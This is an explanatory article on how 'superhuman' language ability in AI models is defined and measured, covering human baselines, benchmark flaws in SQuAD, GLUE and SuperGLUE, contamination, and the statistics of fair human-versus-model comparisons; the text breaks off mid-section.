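# Superhuman language ability in AI models: how it is defined, how it is tested, and when it would be dangerous

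## What does "superhuman" mean when the skill is language?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the program's many internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers usually then train it further on particular tasks, or on people's ratings of its replies, and the result can answer questions, write letters and hold a conversation. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are examples.

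Researchers measure how good such a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 88 out of 100 means little by itself, since the tasks may be easy or hard, so test designers often give the same tasks to a stated group of people. That group's score is the human baseline. Announcements that a model is superhuman at language are normally based on a comparison with a human baseline, and much of the trouble with them is that the words "language" and "human" are vague.

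"Language" covers at least five skills that researchers test separately:

- Understanding text. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, and the score is the share of right answers.
- Predicting text. The usual score is perplexity, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next.
- Judging and analysing grammar. The model picks the acceptable sentence out of a pair, or explains how a sentence is built.
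- Translating and writing. Many different outputs can be good, so somebody has to rate them or choose between them.
- Changing minds. Researchers measure people's attitudes or behaviour after a conversation and compare them with a control group. The difference is the persuasive effect.

These scores have no common unit. A model could be much better than people at prediction but worse at translation, and an average of the two scores would not be very informative.

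### Command of a language and use of it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of competence that people ordinarily treat as one when they talk about "good English". Formal competence is command of a language's rules and statistical regularities. An English speaker with formal competence knows that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not. She uses a plural verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the nearest noun is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as make a request, reason about a problem, or flatter someone.

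The grounds for the distinction are neurological. Certain areas of the frontal and temporal lobes respond reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. People with global aphasia, usually the result of a stroke, have lost nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations. So in humans the two kinds of competence are separable. This may not be true of language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates the question by examining the models' internals.

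Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against inferring good thinking from fluent text, or a bad command of language from bad thinking. In an April 2024 revision, they judged that models had come near human level in formal competence in English but remained patchy in functional competence. Their judgment of functional competence is now out of date. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten abilities worth ten points each, using tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most mental tasks.) GPT-4, from 2023, scored zero for solving novel problems on the spot, four for mathematics, and six for reading and writing. GPT-5, from 2025, scored seven, ten and ten.

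It is hard to test language ability beyond grammar without also testing other abilities. Mahowald and colleagues name four non-linguistic capacities that an average conversation requires: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning. For example, a reading test might include this question: "Anna put the milk in the fridge and went out. Ben moved it to the table. Where will Anna look for it?" The grammar is simple, and any difficulty lies in working out what Anna doesn't know, so we would learn very little about a model's English from a wrong answer.

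Formal and functional language skills both involve meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. One of their examples is the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models of the time were sensitive to its form but could still fail to conclude, when told that the syntax is better, that the semantics must be better too.

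Background knowledge can also inflate a model's score on a reading test. A model trained on much of the web has more facts to draw on than any human reader, and it may answer from those facts when the passage was supposed to supply the answer. If it does, outscoring people is doubtful evidence that it reads better than they do. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

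Designers of general AI tests disagree about how to classify language. Hendrycks and colleagues treat reading and writing as a separate category with four parts (recognising words, comprehension, composition, and knowledge of English usage), and put factual knowledge and the understanding of other minds in other categories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten mental faculties, none of which is language. It puts producing text under "generation", together with speech and bodily movement. There is a case for each arrangement. A test that required no knowledge or reasoning would isolate grammar, but it would leave out nearly everything people use language for.

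### Four choices behind the word

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, across which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The size of the lead is a fourth. Until someone specifies all four, the word "superhuman" has no definite meaning, and two people can look at the same scores and disagree about whether it applies.

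Whether a system counts as superhuman usually depends most on the reference class, the group of people it is compared with. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to grade AI systems against people. It proposes five levels above a zero level for ordinary software. The examples are the paper's own approximate placements of narrow systems, meaning systems built for or judged on a limited set of tasks.

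| Level | Required performance | Examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Leading language models at short essays |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
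| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Stockfish at chess, AlphaFold at predicting protein structures |

From level 2 up, the percentiles count only "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. A model's English writing is therefore ranked against that of literate, fluent English speakers, and outperforming people who can't write English doesn't raise its percentile.

Testing a sample of people can show, with a known margin of error, that a model beats the median or the 90th percentile, but it can't show that the model beats everyone, which is what the top rung requires. If 3% of skilled adults were better than the model, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. To rule out with the same confidence that even one in a million is better, the model would have to outscore everyone in a sample of about three million. Burnell and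 colleagues face the same problem and note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. In chess, ratings identify the strongest players and a program can play them directly, but nobody keeps such a ranking for reading or for writing letters.

Testers can check the more modest claim that a model is superhuman on a stated task, meaning that it does better than every person in a stated reference class under stated conditions.

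Other frameworks compare AI with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "well-educated adult", and specify that they mean abilities one such person frequently has. They would call the pooled knowledge and skill of all such adults superhuman. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest bar of the three, describing artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which would mean something like a company or a research institute.

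These choices can change whether a system counts as superhuman. Almost nobody in a representative sample of American high-school graduates reads Finnish, so even a bad Finnish-to-English translation program would outperform nearly everyone in the sample. Under the rule that Morris and colleagues adopted, the same program would be compared only with people who can translate Finnish, and it might well come last. Persuasion has the opposite problem. Almost every adult persuades someone occasionally, so it is unclear whether the skilled adults are all of them or only those who do it for a living.

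In this invented example, a model scores 88 out of 100 on a reading test, and the testers give the same test to four groups.

| Group (invented) | Average score | Best score in the group | The model's 88 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-olds | 52 | 81 | above every member |
| Adults picked at random | 71 | 96 | above average |
| University graduates | 88 | 97 | average |
| Professional editors | 94 | 99 | below average |

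The model and the test are the same in every row. If "human level" means the group's average, the model is above, at, or below human level depending on whom the testers recruited. In the strict sense, it is superhuman only against the ten-year-olds. Someone writing a press release could cite the second row and accurately write "surpasses human performance" without saying which humans took the test.

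The margin is how much better the model must be. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems up to superintelligence, gives a formula. For a family of similar tasks, take the model's average quality $q_A$ and the average quality $q_H$ of a panel of human experts, and divide the gap by its standard error:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

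Here $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The model counts as ahead in that family if $m$ reaches a chosen threshold, such as 2 (roughly 95% confidence).

Suppose a model leads by an average of 3 points over 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 (these numbers are again invented). The standard error is 2 and $m$ is 1.5, so the model falls short. With 100 tasks and the same lead and standard deviation, $m$ is 3 and the model passes. But with 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.3 points also gives an $m$ of 3. The formula measures how sure the testers can be that a lead exists, so a model can pass a large enough test with a lead too small for any reader to notice. Anyone who wants "superhuman" to mean a difference that matters in practice also has to set a minimum size for the lead.

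The conditions include time, tools and length. A translator with a dictionary and a week to work is harder to beat than the same translator with ten minutes and no dictionary. A model may match good writers over a single page but lose coherence over three hundred. Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions and the same access to tools on both sides, which sounds fair. Morris and colleagues leave the question of tools open, with good reason. They argue that a driver without modern safety aids is an uninformative comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, because real drivers have those aids. The parallel for language would be a professional who already works with AI tools. A model that beats unaided professionals might add nothing to what such a professional can already do.

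A model's performance also depends on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write instructions that brought out its best work. A language model can likewise perform better for its developers than for other users.

Breadth is how many tasks the claim covers. Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general. They do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, but guess that it is very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, with steps from a single task to a set of closely related tasks, then several different domains, and finally everything the human mind can do. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous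 AI* measures breadth as the share of task families in which the model clears the margin. If the five language skills were the families and a model cleared the margin in three, its coverage would be 0.6. The result would also depend on which languages were tested. Mahowald and colleagues caution against assuming that success in English extends to languages with little written material, languages built very differently from English, or signed languages.

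### Passing for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that language models pass this three-party version, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that other researchers who ran the test in their own ways have had different results.

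The Turing test does not measure how close a machine is to superhuman language ability, although a pass is sometimes taken to mean that machines have caught up with people at language and will surpass them next. If interrogators cannot tell the machine from a person, they pick it as the human half the time. That is a kind of human parity, meaning no measurable difference from a stated group of people. A machine picked more often than that would be better than real people at seeming human, but its prose and comprehension might be no better than theirs. Superior ability can even make the test harder to pass, because translating a paragraph into twelve languages in two seconds would reveal that the model is a machine. A model with superhuman skills therefore has to hide them to pass.

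Morris and colleagues think the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool, and they reject it as a measure of AGI. The result also depends on who is talking to whom, and about what. *Cultural Competence in Context* makes this point with a Turing test in Finnish, which has far less training text than English. A model passed that test too, but the study attributes the result to the setting as well as the model. The instructions that tell the model what role to play affect the result so much that the researchers had the model write them, to reduce their own influence on the outcome.

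The test is still useful because it measures imitation. A program that can reliably pass as a person would interest fraudsters and propagandists, whether or not it writes better than they do.

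## What did models show by beating people on language-understanding benchmarks?

A reading test with an answer key avoids the main weakness of the Turing test, because the result doesn't depend on how easily a judge is fooled. Between September 2018 and December 2020, AI systems beat the human baselines on three well-known English tests, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and some researchers began to call the systems superhuman. The evidence for that was weak, largely because of how the human scores were obtained.

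### From SQuAD to SuperGLUE

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, came out in 2016 with about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. The reader answers each one by picking out words from the passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage doesn't answer, so the reader must also recognize when there is no answer to pick out. People scored 89.5 on it and the best model scored 66.3. A program that declined to answer anything would have scored 48.9.

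GLUE (2018) collects nine tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. In May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured a human baseline of 87.1, when the best model had 83.9. By early July, a model had reached 88.4. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) offered a replacement with eight harder tasks, chosen to be beyond the models of the day but within reach of most college-educated English speakers. They expected the gap between models and people to be hard to close, but models closed it in less than twenty months.

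| Test | People | An early model | Models pass people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (2016) | 91.2 | 77.8 | September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | 89.5 | 66.3 | March 2019 |
| GLUE (2018) | 87.1 | 70.0 | by July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 89.8 | 71.5 | December 2020 |

The two SQuAD dates come from the AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field.

One SuperGLUE item illustrates the difficulty. Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful", and the question is whether "he" means Pete. Either name would fit grammatically, so the reader has to infer that "he" is Mark because Mark is the one who lied. People scored 100 on questions of this kind. BERT scored 64.3, slightly worse than a program that gives the same answer every time (65.1).

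*DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's model of the same name averaged 89.9 on SuperGLUE on 29 December 2020, against a human baseline of 89.8, and was the first single model to pass that baseline. The paper also says the model was nowhere near human-level understanding, since people can learn a new task from few examples or none.

DeBERTa led people by only 0.1 points on the average of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, and was ahead on three of them and behind on five. Its largest lead by far, about 9 points, was on MultiRC, in which the reader sees a paragraph, a question and a list of possible answers, and marks each answer true or false. Without MultiRC, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9. SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic tests that don't count towards the average. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) counted them, and put the best DeBERTa entry at 98.7% of the human level.

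### The 2023 audit

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) re-examined how the human scores on natural language understanding (NLU) benchmarks were obtained. By then, on six of ten SuperGLUE tasks, counting the diagnostics, at least one of the top five systems had scored higher than people.

| Task | What the reader does | Best system | People | Items people answered |
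|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes/no question about a passage | 92.4 | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 |
| CB | Judges whether a text commits its writer to a claim | 98.6 | 95.8 | 100 of 250 |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100 of 500 |
| MultiRC | Marks each possible answer true or false | 89.6 | 81.8 | all 166 |
| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name from a news story | 96.4 | 91.7 | all 10,000 |
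| RTE | Judges whether one text follows from another | 96.0 | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 |
| WiC | Judges whether a word has the same sense twice | 77.7 | 80.0 | 300 of 1,400 |
| WSC | Works out what a pronoun refers to | 98.6 | 100.0 | all 146 |
| AX-g (diagnostic) | Resolves pronouns regardless of gender | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100 of 356 |
| AX-b (diagnostic) | Judges varied sentence pairs | 72.9 | 76.6 | 100 of 1,104 |

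One of the six wins, on AX-g, looks spurious. The AX-g score is the percentage of item pairs on which a system's answer stays the same when the pronoun changes gender, so a system can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every item, as Wang and colleagues had warned. The system that scored 100.0 on AX-g scored −0.4 on AX-b, about what blind guessing would get. The other four top systems all scored below people on AX-g.

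On half the tasks, people had answered only 100 items, while the systems answered the whole test, so the human scores are rather rough. If people get 89 out of 100 BoolQ questions right, the standard error is about 3 points, and their score on the full test could plausibly lie between 83 and 95, a range that includes the best system's 92.4.

Sampling error can't explain the gap on ReCoRD, because people answered every question. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the pay of $3.60 an hour may account for some of it. But nobody reran the test at a higher rate, and the BoolQ workers scored only 89.0 at $23.75 an hour. Another possible reason is that the human score for ReCoRD comes from one additional worker per question, according to *ReCoRD* (2018), whereas the score for BoolQ is the majority vote of five.

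SQuAD shows how much the scoring rule matters. Its usual measure, F1, counts the words that an answer shares with the key. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that are in the key, and $R$ is the share of the key's words that are in the answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and a person writes "monsoon trough", SQuAD ignores "the", so $P$ is 1, $R$ is one half, and a sensible answer gets an F1 of 0.67. The same answer scores 0 on exact match, the stricter measure. *SQuAD* (2016) scored people by treating one worker's answer as the human attempt and the other workers' answers as the key. This gave a human F1 of 86.8%, and most of the mismatches were harmless differences like the one above.

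Other papers report different human scores for the same test. *Know What You Don't Know* lists the human F1 as 91.2, while *NewsQA* (2016) measured 80.7 using its own method. The best published model in late 2016 scored 77.8, so it trailed people by about 3 points or about 13, depending on which human score is used.

The answer keys also had mistakes. One MultiRC paragraph makes clear that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at 81. According to the key, "At the age of 81" is true, "81" is false, "80 years old" is true and "80" is false. Another key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Nobody can get full marks on these questions by understanding the paragraph. DeBERTa passed the human average because of its MultiRC score, so I would put little weight on that milestone.

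Some of the choices raised the human scores, though. Many of these scores come from small groups of workers voting on each answer. Five workers voting will usually do better than one of them alone because individual mistakes cancel out, so a model could score below the group and still read better than most of its members.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A model can also earn a high score without doing what the test is supposed to measure. In an inference task, for example, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build such a test, researchers often show crowdworkers a sentence and ask them to write one that contradicts it. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage" (an invented example), a worker in a hurry may write "Nobody is on stage". If enough workers do this, "nobody" and "not" appear mainly in contradictions,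 and a model trained on these pairs can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees one of those words. The shortcut also works on the test, because the same workers wrote the test items.

Researchers have checked for this by hiding the first sentence, which leaves the model nothing to infer from. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, models on several inference tests still did better than a program that always gives the most common answer. In other experiments, researchers wrote new items in which the familiar cues no longer pointed to the right answer. BERT, which had scored nearly as well as people on the original test, scored at or below chance on these.

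Models can also score higher because their training data contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a test that asks for facts without supplying a passage. The model BART scored 76% on familiar questions but under 2% on those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

A model can even score higher by using a shortcut than by reading carefully. In one CB item, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the reader has to decide whether "they should abolish it" is true, false or unknown. The answer key gives "false". Tedeschi and colleagues object that not believing something is different from believing its opposite, so a strict reader would choose "unknown" and be marked wrong. They found that in most CB items the claim counts as false if it appears after a phrase like "don't think" and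 as true otherwise, so a model that learns this pattern gets those items right.

These results mean that a score on the original items isn't enough to tell whether a model reads well or has learned the habits of the people who wrote the test. New items written by different people would help to tell these apart. Some of the high scores may still reflect good reading.

### Ambiguous questions

People lose marks on ambiguous questions however well they read. Suppose a share $a$ of the items is ambiguous, and a perfect reader agrees with the key on a share $p$ of those. Her expected score is

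$$1 - a(1-p)$$

If a fifth of a benchmark's items are ambiguous, a perfect reader who agrees with the answer key on half of those will score 90%. A model that understands the passages equally well, but has learned from thousands of examples which kinds of answer are usually marked correct, might match the key on 80% of the ambiguous items and score 96%. It would beat the reader without having understood anything she missed.

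Nangia and Bowman found signs of this in GLUE. When they kept only the items on which all five of their workers agreed, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. Some of the human gain is automatic, because dropping the items workers disagreed on also drops items that were hard for people. But the two paraphrase tasks had some of the largest jumps, and the researchers had trouble writing instructions for those tasks that matched the answer key.

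One of those tasks is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. BERT got 89.3% right and people got 80.4%. The people had seen 20 practice examples, while BERT had trained on 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training to 1,000 examples, its score dropped to 77.8%, below the people's. Its lead seems to have come from training on so many examples of what the dataset counts as a duplicate.

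WiC has a similar problem. The reader has to decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, without a dictionary that defines the separate senses. Tedeschi and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference. One item pairs "Fall asleep" with a sentence about a woman who "fell to pieces" after losing her work. According to the answer key, "fall" has the same sense in both. Of the 25 people, 7 agreed and 17 disagreed. On three of the six items, most of the group disagreed with the key.

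Six items are too few to estimate how common such cases are. People still led models on WiC in 2023, by 80.0 to 77.7, so ambiguity doesn't always put models ahead. But because of that ambiguity, the 20 points people missed shouldn't count as failures to understand English.

Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that language models had superhuman performance, and that without properly designed comparisons nobody could claim that people were still better either. That seems right to me. The second point is easy to forget, but a flawed comparison doesn't show which side is better.

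### GPT-5's full marks

The systems in the 2023 comparison were trained on examples of each task. General-purpose chatbots scored well below them. Tedeschi and colleagues report that ChatGPT, without such training, scored 58.0 on COPA, where random guessing would score 50.

General-purpose models have improved a great deal since. On the October 2025 scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's ten points for reading and writing, against GPT-4's six, break down like this:

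| Part | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters and words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Writing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| English usage | 3 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-4 had trouble with seemingly trivial tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, because it processes text in tokens. It also couldn't take in long documents or proofread them carefully. GPT-5 fixed these problems, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

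This is real progress, but ten out of ten can't show superhuman skill. A model gets nothing extra for exceeding the pass marks, so any later model that reads and writes better than GPT-5 will also score ten. One of the reading points requires more than 90% on ReCoRD, among other tests. People scored about 91.5% on it in 2018, and DeBERTa had over 94% by the end of 2020. For writing, a model gets all three points if it scores 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. GPT-4 already had those three points, so the scale couldn't have registered any improvement in GPT-5's writing.

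The scale stops at 100 by design, because it compares models with a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues describe full marks across all ten abilities as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a demanding but human standard. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the overall scores so that weak areas count for more, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24%. This changes how the abilities are combined, but each is still capped at 100, so the scale can't measure any improvement in reading beyond a perfect score.

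Some of the pass marks do match a measured human level. Two of these are for tests of theory of mind, the kind of social reasoning needed for the question about Anna and the milk. To get full marks, a model must score at least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as the human levels. GPT-5 got full marks and GPT-4 got none. If the scorers followed their own rule, GPT-5 at least matched people on both tests, but we can't tell from full marks whether it did better than people, or by how much.

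The scale has the same contamination problem as the older benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests, and they advise evaluators to reword the questions or use similar new ones. A model that has learned to read should score almost as well on the reworded questions.

Full marks here show ability only in English, since the example tasks are all specific to that language. In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues found that people still beat AI systems on every task in XTREME, a benchmark that covers dozens of languages, and by 8 points overall, although systems had already overtaken people on SQuAD and most of SuperGLUE. GPT-5's ten points don't show whether the gap on XTREME has closed.

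## How should a fair test against people be designed?

SuperGLUE's faults, such as human scores based on 100 items and mistakes in the answer keys, came largely from putting less care into the human side of the comparison than into the models' side. Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol that treats both sides alike. Testers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at one ability. They then give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outscored on each ability. The protocol was still a plan in March 2026, and Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests had too many gaps and were too exposed to contamination to be used for it.

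Published comparisons between people and models often fall well short of a fair test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues that identified three common faults: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

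### Choosing and recruiting the people

The claim made about a model determines which people it should be compared with. If a company says its model can replace a contract lawyer, it has to test practising contract lawyers. If it says the model can help tenants understand their leases, ordinary adults are the right comparison. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, say testers may want novices, experts or a mixture, but should never use members of the research team.

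Romero and colleagues would like to compare models with everybody on Earth. They grade each test item by the share $p$ of the world's population that could answer it:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, an item that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and an item that one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Nobody has given these items to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers use language models to estimate $p$. They give the model the item, a description of a group that took the test, and the share of that group that got the item right, and the model estimates the share for a larger population.

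The researchers checked this method on data where they already knew the larger group's results. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the smaller group's unadjusted score. The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, where the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true figures was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted scores, so by that measure the language models made the figures worse.

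Items that the researchers' scale rated as more demanding in comprehension and expression were hardly any harder for people, according to the estimates. So a model that reaches a high level on that scale may not have done anything that few people can do. For now, a real sample of people from a narrower group is better evidence.

Testers need the people they choose to try hard. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check whether people understand the task and whether the pay is fair. For the main study, they suggest a few attention checks and some easy questions with clear answers, which expose people who are clicking at random. Shuffling the items for each person keeps fatigue from always affecting the same ones.

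However, removing careless people can go too far. Tedeschi and colleagues report that for six SuperGLUE tasks, workers qualified only if they scored at or above the median during training. This excludes people who tried but read badly, as well as those who weren't trying. The resulting baseline reflects the better-scoring applicants, so calling it "human performance" understates what the model had to beat.

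Motivating experts costs more. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose scientific experiments, has an unusually strong human baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks, from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the human score.

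Using the best human attempt at each task sets a higher standard than the average expert. The better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts. The combined score may also be higher than any one of them could achieve, because different people can do best on different tasks. This is a sensible standard for a claim that a model beats experts, provided the report explains how the human score was calculated.

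### How many people?

Suppose the company tests $n$ randomly chosen lawyers and the model outscores them all. Some lawyers outside the sample could still be better. If a share $p$ of all lawyers would beat the model, each lawyer in the sample has a probability of $1-p$ of losing to it, and the probability that all $n$ lose is $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

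$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 56 people, $0.05^{1/56}$ is about 0.948, so up to 5.2% of lawyers could still be better than the model.

| People tested, all outscored | Share who could still be better (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that a model is above the 99th percentile, a test needs at least 299 people, even if the model beats all of them. If one person beats it, the test needs at least 473. When the model beats all $n$ people tested, the 95% upper limit on the share of the population that would beat it is about $3/n$.

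The calculation assumes a random sample from the reference class. Lawyers who answer an advertisement for paid testing may be less busy and perhaps less skilled than other lawyers. Recruiting more of them doesn't correct this bias, and the bound applies only to lawyers who answer such advertisements.

It also assumes that scores contain no error. A lawyer who reads slightly better than the model may score lower through bad luck with the questions. If every such lawyer had an independent one-in-two chance of scoring lower, the model could outscore all 56 people even if up to 10.4% of lawyers were better, twice the figure in the table. Luck may also have raised the model's score. All 56 comparisons use that same score, so testing more people won't remove the error, but more questions and repeated runs will reduce it.

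Burnell and colleagues set their highest standard at the 99th percentile of the human sample, rather than at its best score, because of the uncertainty around a maximum. The best score belongs to one person, who may be exceptional or merely lucky. It also tends to rise as the sample grows, so a company could make its target easier by recruiting fewer people. A larger sample makes an estimate of the 99th percentile more precise without steadily raising it.

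To support a claim that the model beats everyone, testers would do better to seek out the people with the best records, as IBM did when it matched Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov. Beating the strongest known contract lawyers would be persuasive evidence, although testers couldn't use it to calculate what percentage of the population the model beats.

### The same test for both sides

People and the model should get the same items, instructions, worked examples and answer format. If the full test is too long for people, Cowley and colleagues advise giving them a smaller set of items whose main features match those of the model's set as closely as possible. Giving each person a random selection of items is a simple way to do this, and the participants can together cover the whole test.

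Identical conditions can still be unfair. A model doesn't get tired, but a person answering the two-hundredth question about a lease may be too tired to try hard. If the claim is about understanding leases, the testers should allow breaks and let people look back at the document. But if the claim is about getting through a thousand leases in a week, fatigue is part of what they want to measure. Cowley and colleagues suggest listing everything the task demands of a person, such as memory and concentration, and deciding which demands belong in the comparison.

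The test can handicap the model too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes earlier work showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what models can do. A model that understands a clause can get the same score as one that misread it if it puts its answer in the wrong box or refuses to answer because of its safety training. Testers therefore need to use practice items to try several ways of presenting the task to the model, and to pilot the human version just as thoroughly.

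The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on one try, and its tries are independent. With five tries per question, it will get at least one right about 99% of the time ($1-0.4^5$). Testers who use the answer key to pick the best of the five can't fairly compare this score with that of people who had one try. But if the system can pick its best answer without help, the extra tries are part of how it normally works, and the testers only need to report how much computing the extra tries used.

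Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets to keep the items out of training data. Tedeschi and colleagues add that developers shouldn't draw training and test items from the same documents, and that the test items should be replaced from time to time. For the contract test, this might mean commissioning new contracts, because a model may have seen both a published contract and several lawyers' discussions of it.

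The items should also vary in format, because the quirks of a single format can help or hurt both people and models. If the model leads on multiple-choice questions but trails when it has to explain the same clauses in its own words, its lead may reflect skill at multiple choice. Difficulty should vary too. Burnell and colleagues want some items that people find easy and AI systems find hard, and others at the limit of human ability.

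### Tools, speed and length

Modern AI products can search the web, run programs and call other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone also wouldn't show how the product performs in use.

The disadvantage of allowing tools is that they can change what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that if the system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. In the contract test, a search might turn up a law firm's explanation of the same clause.

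In the most informative design, both the people and the AI system take the test with and without tools. Scores without tools are relevant to claims about reading, while scores with tools are relevant to claims about legal work, since real lawyers look things up. A system that outscores people only when it has tools may still be very useful or very dangerous, but the company shouldn't describe it as a better reader.

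The same time limit lets a model do more work than a person. In the ten minutes a lawyer needs to read a contract, a model can write and revise many answers. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed as well as accuracy, which lets readers decide how much speed should count.

When a model's advantage may come from speed or length, testers can run the comparison twice, once with the model held to a human pace and word count and once without limits. Researchers did something similar in a persuasion experiment that limited an AI to human speed. The restricted test shows whether the model chooses better words and arguments. The unrestricted test matters more for judging danger because it is closer to what people would face outside the laboratory, where nobody has to slow the model down.

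### When nobody knows the right answer

So far the contract test has had an answer key. But a model that is better than the people who wrote the key will lose marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a way to compare a model with people when the right answers are unknown. It works for tasks in which people and the model choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative".

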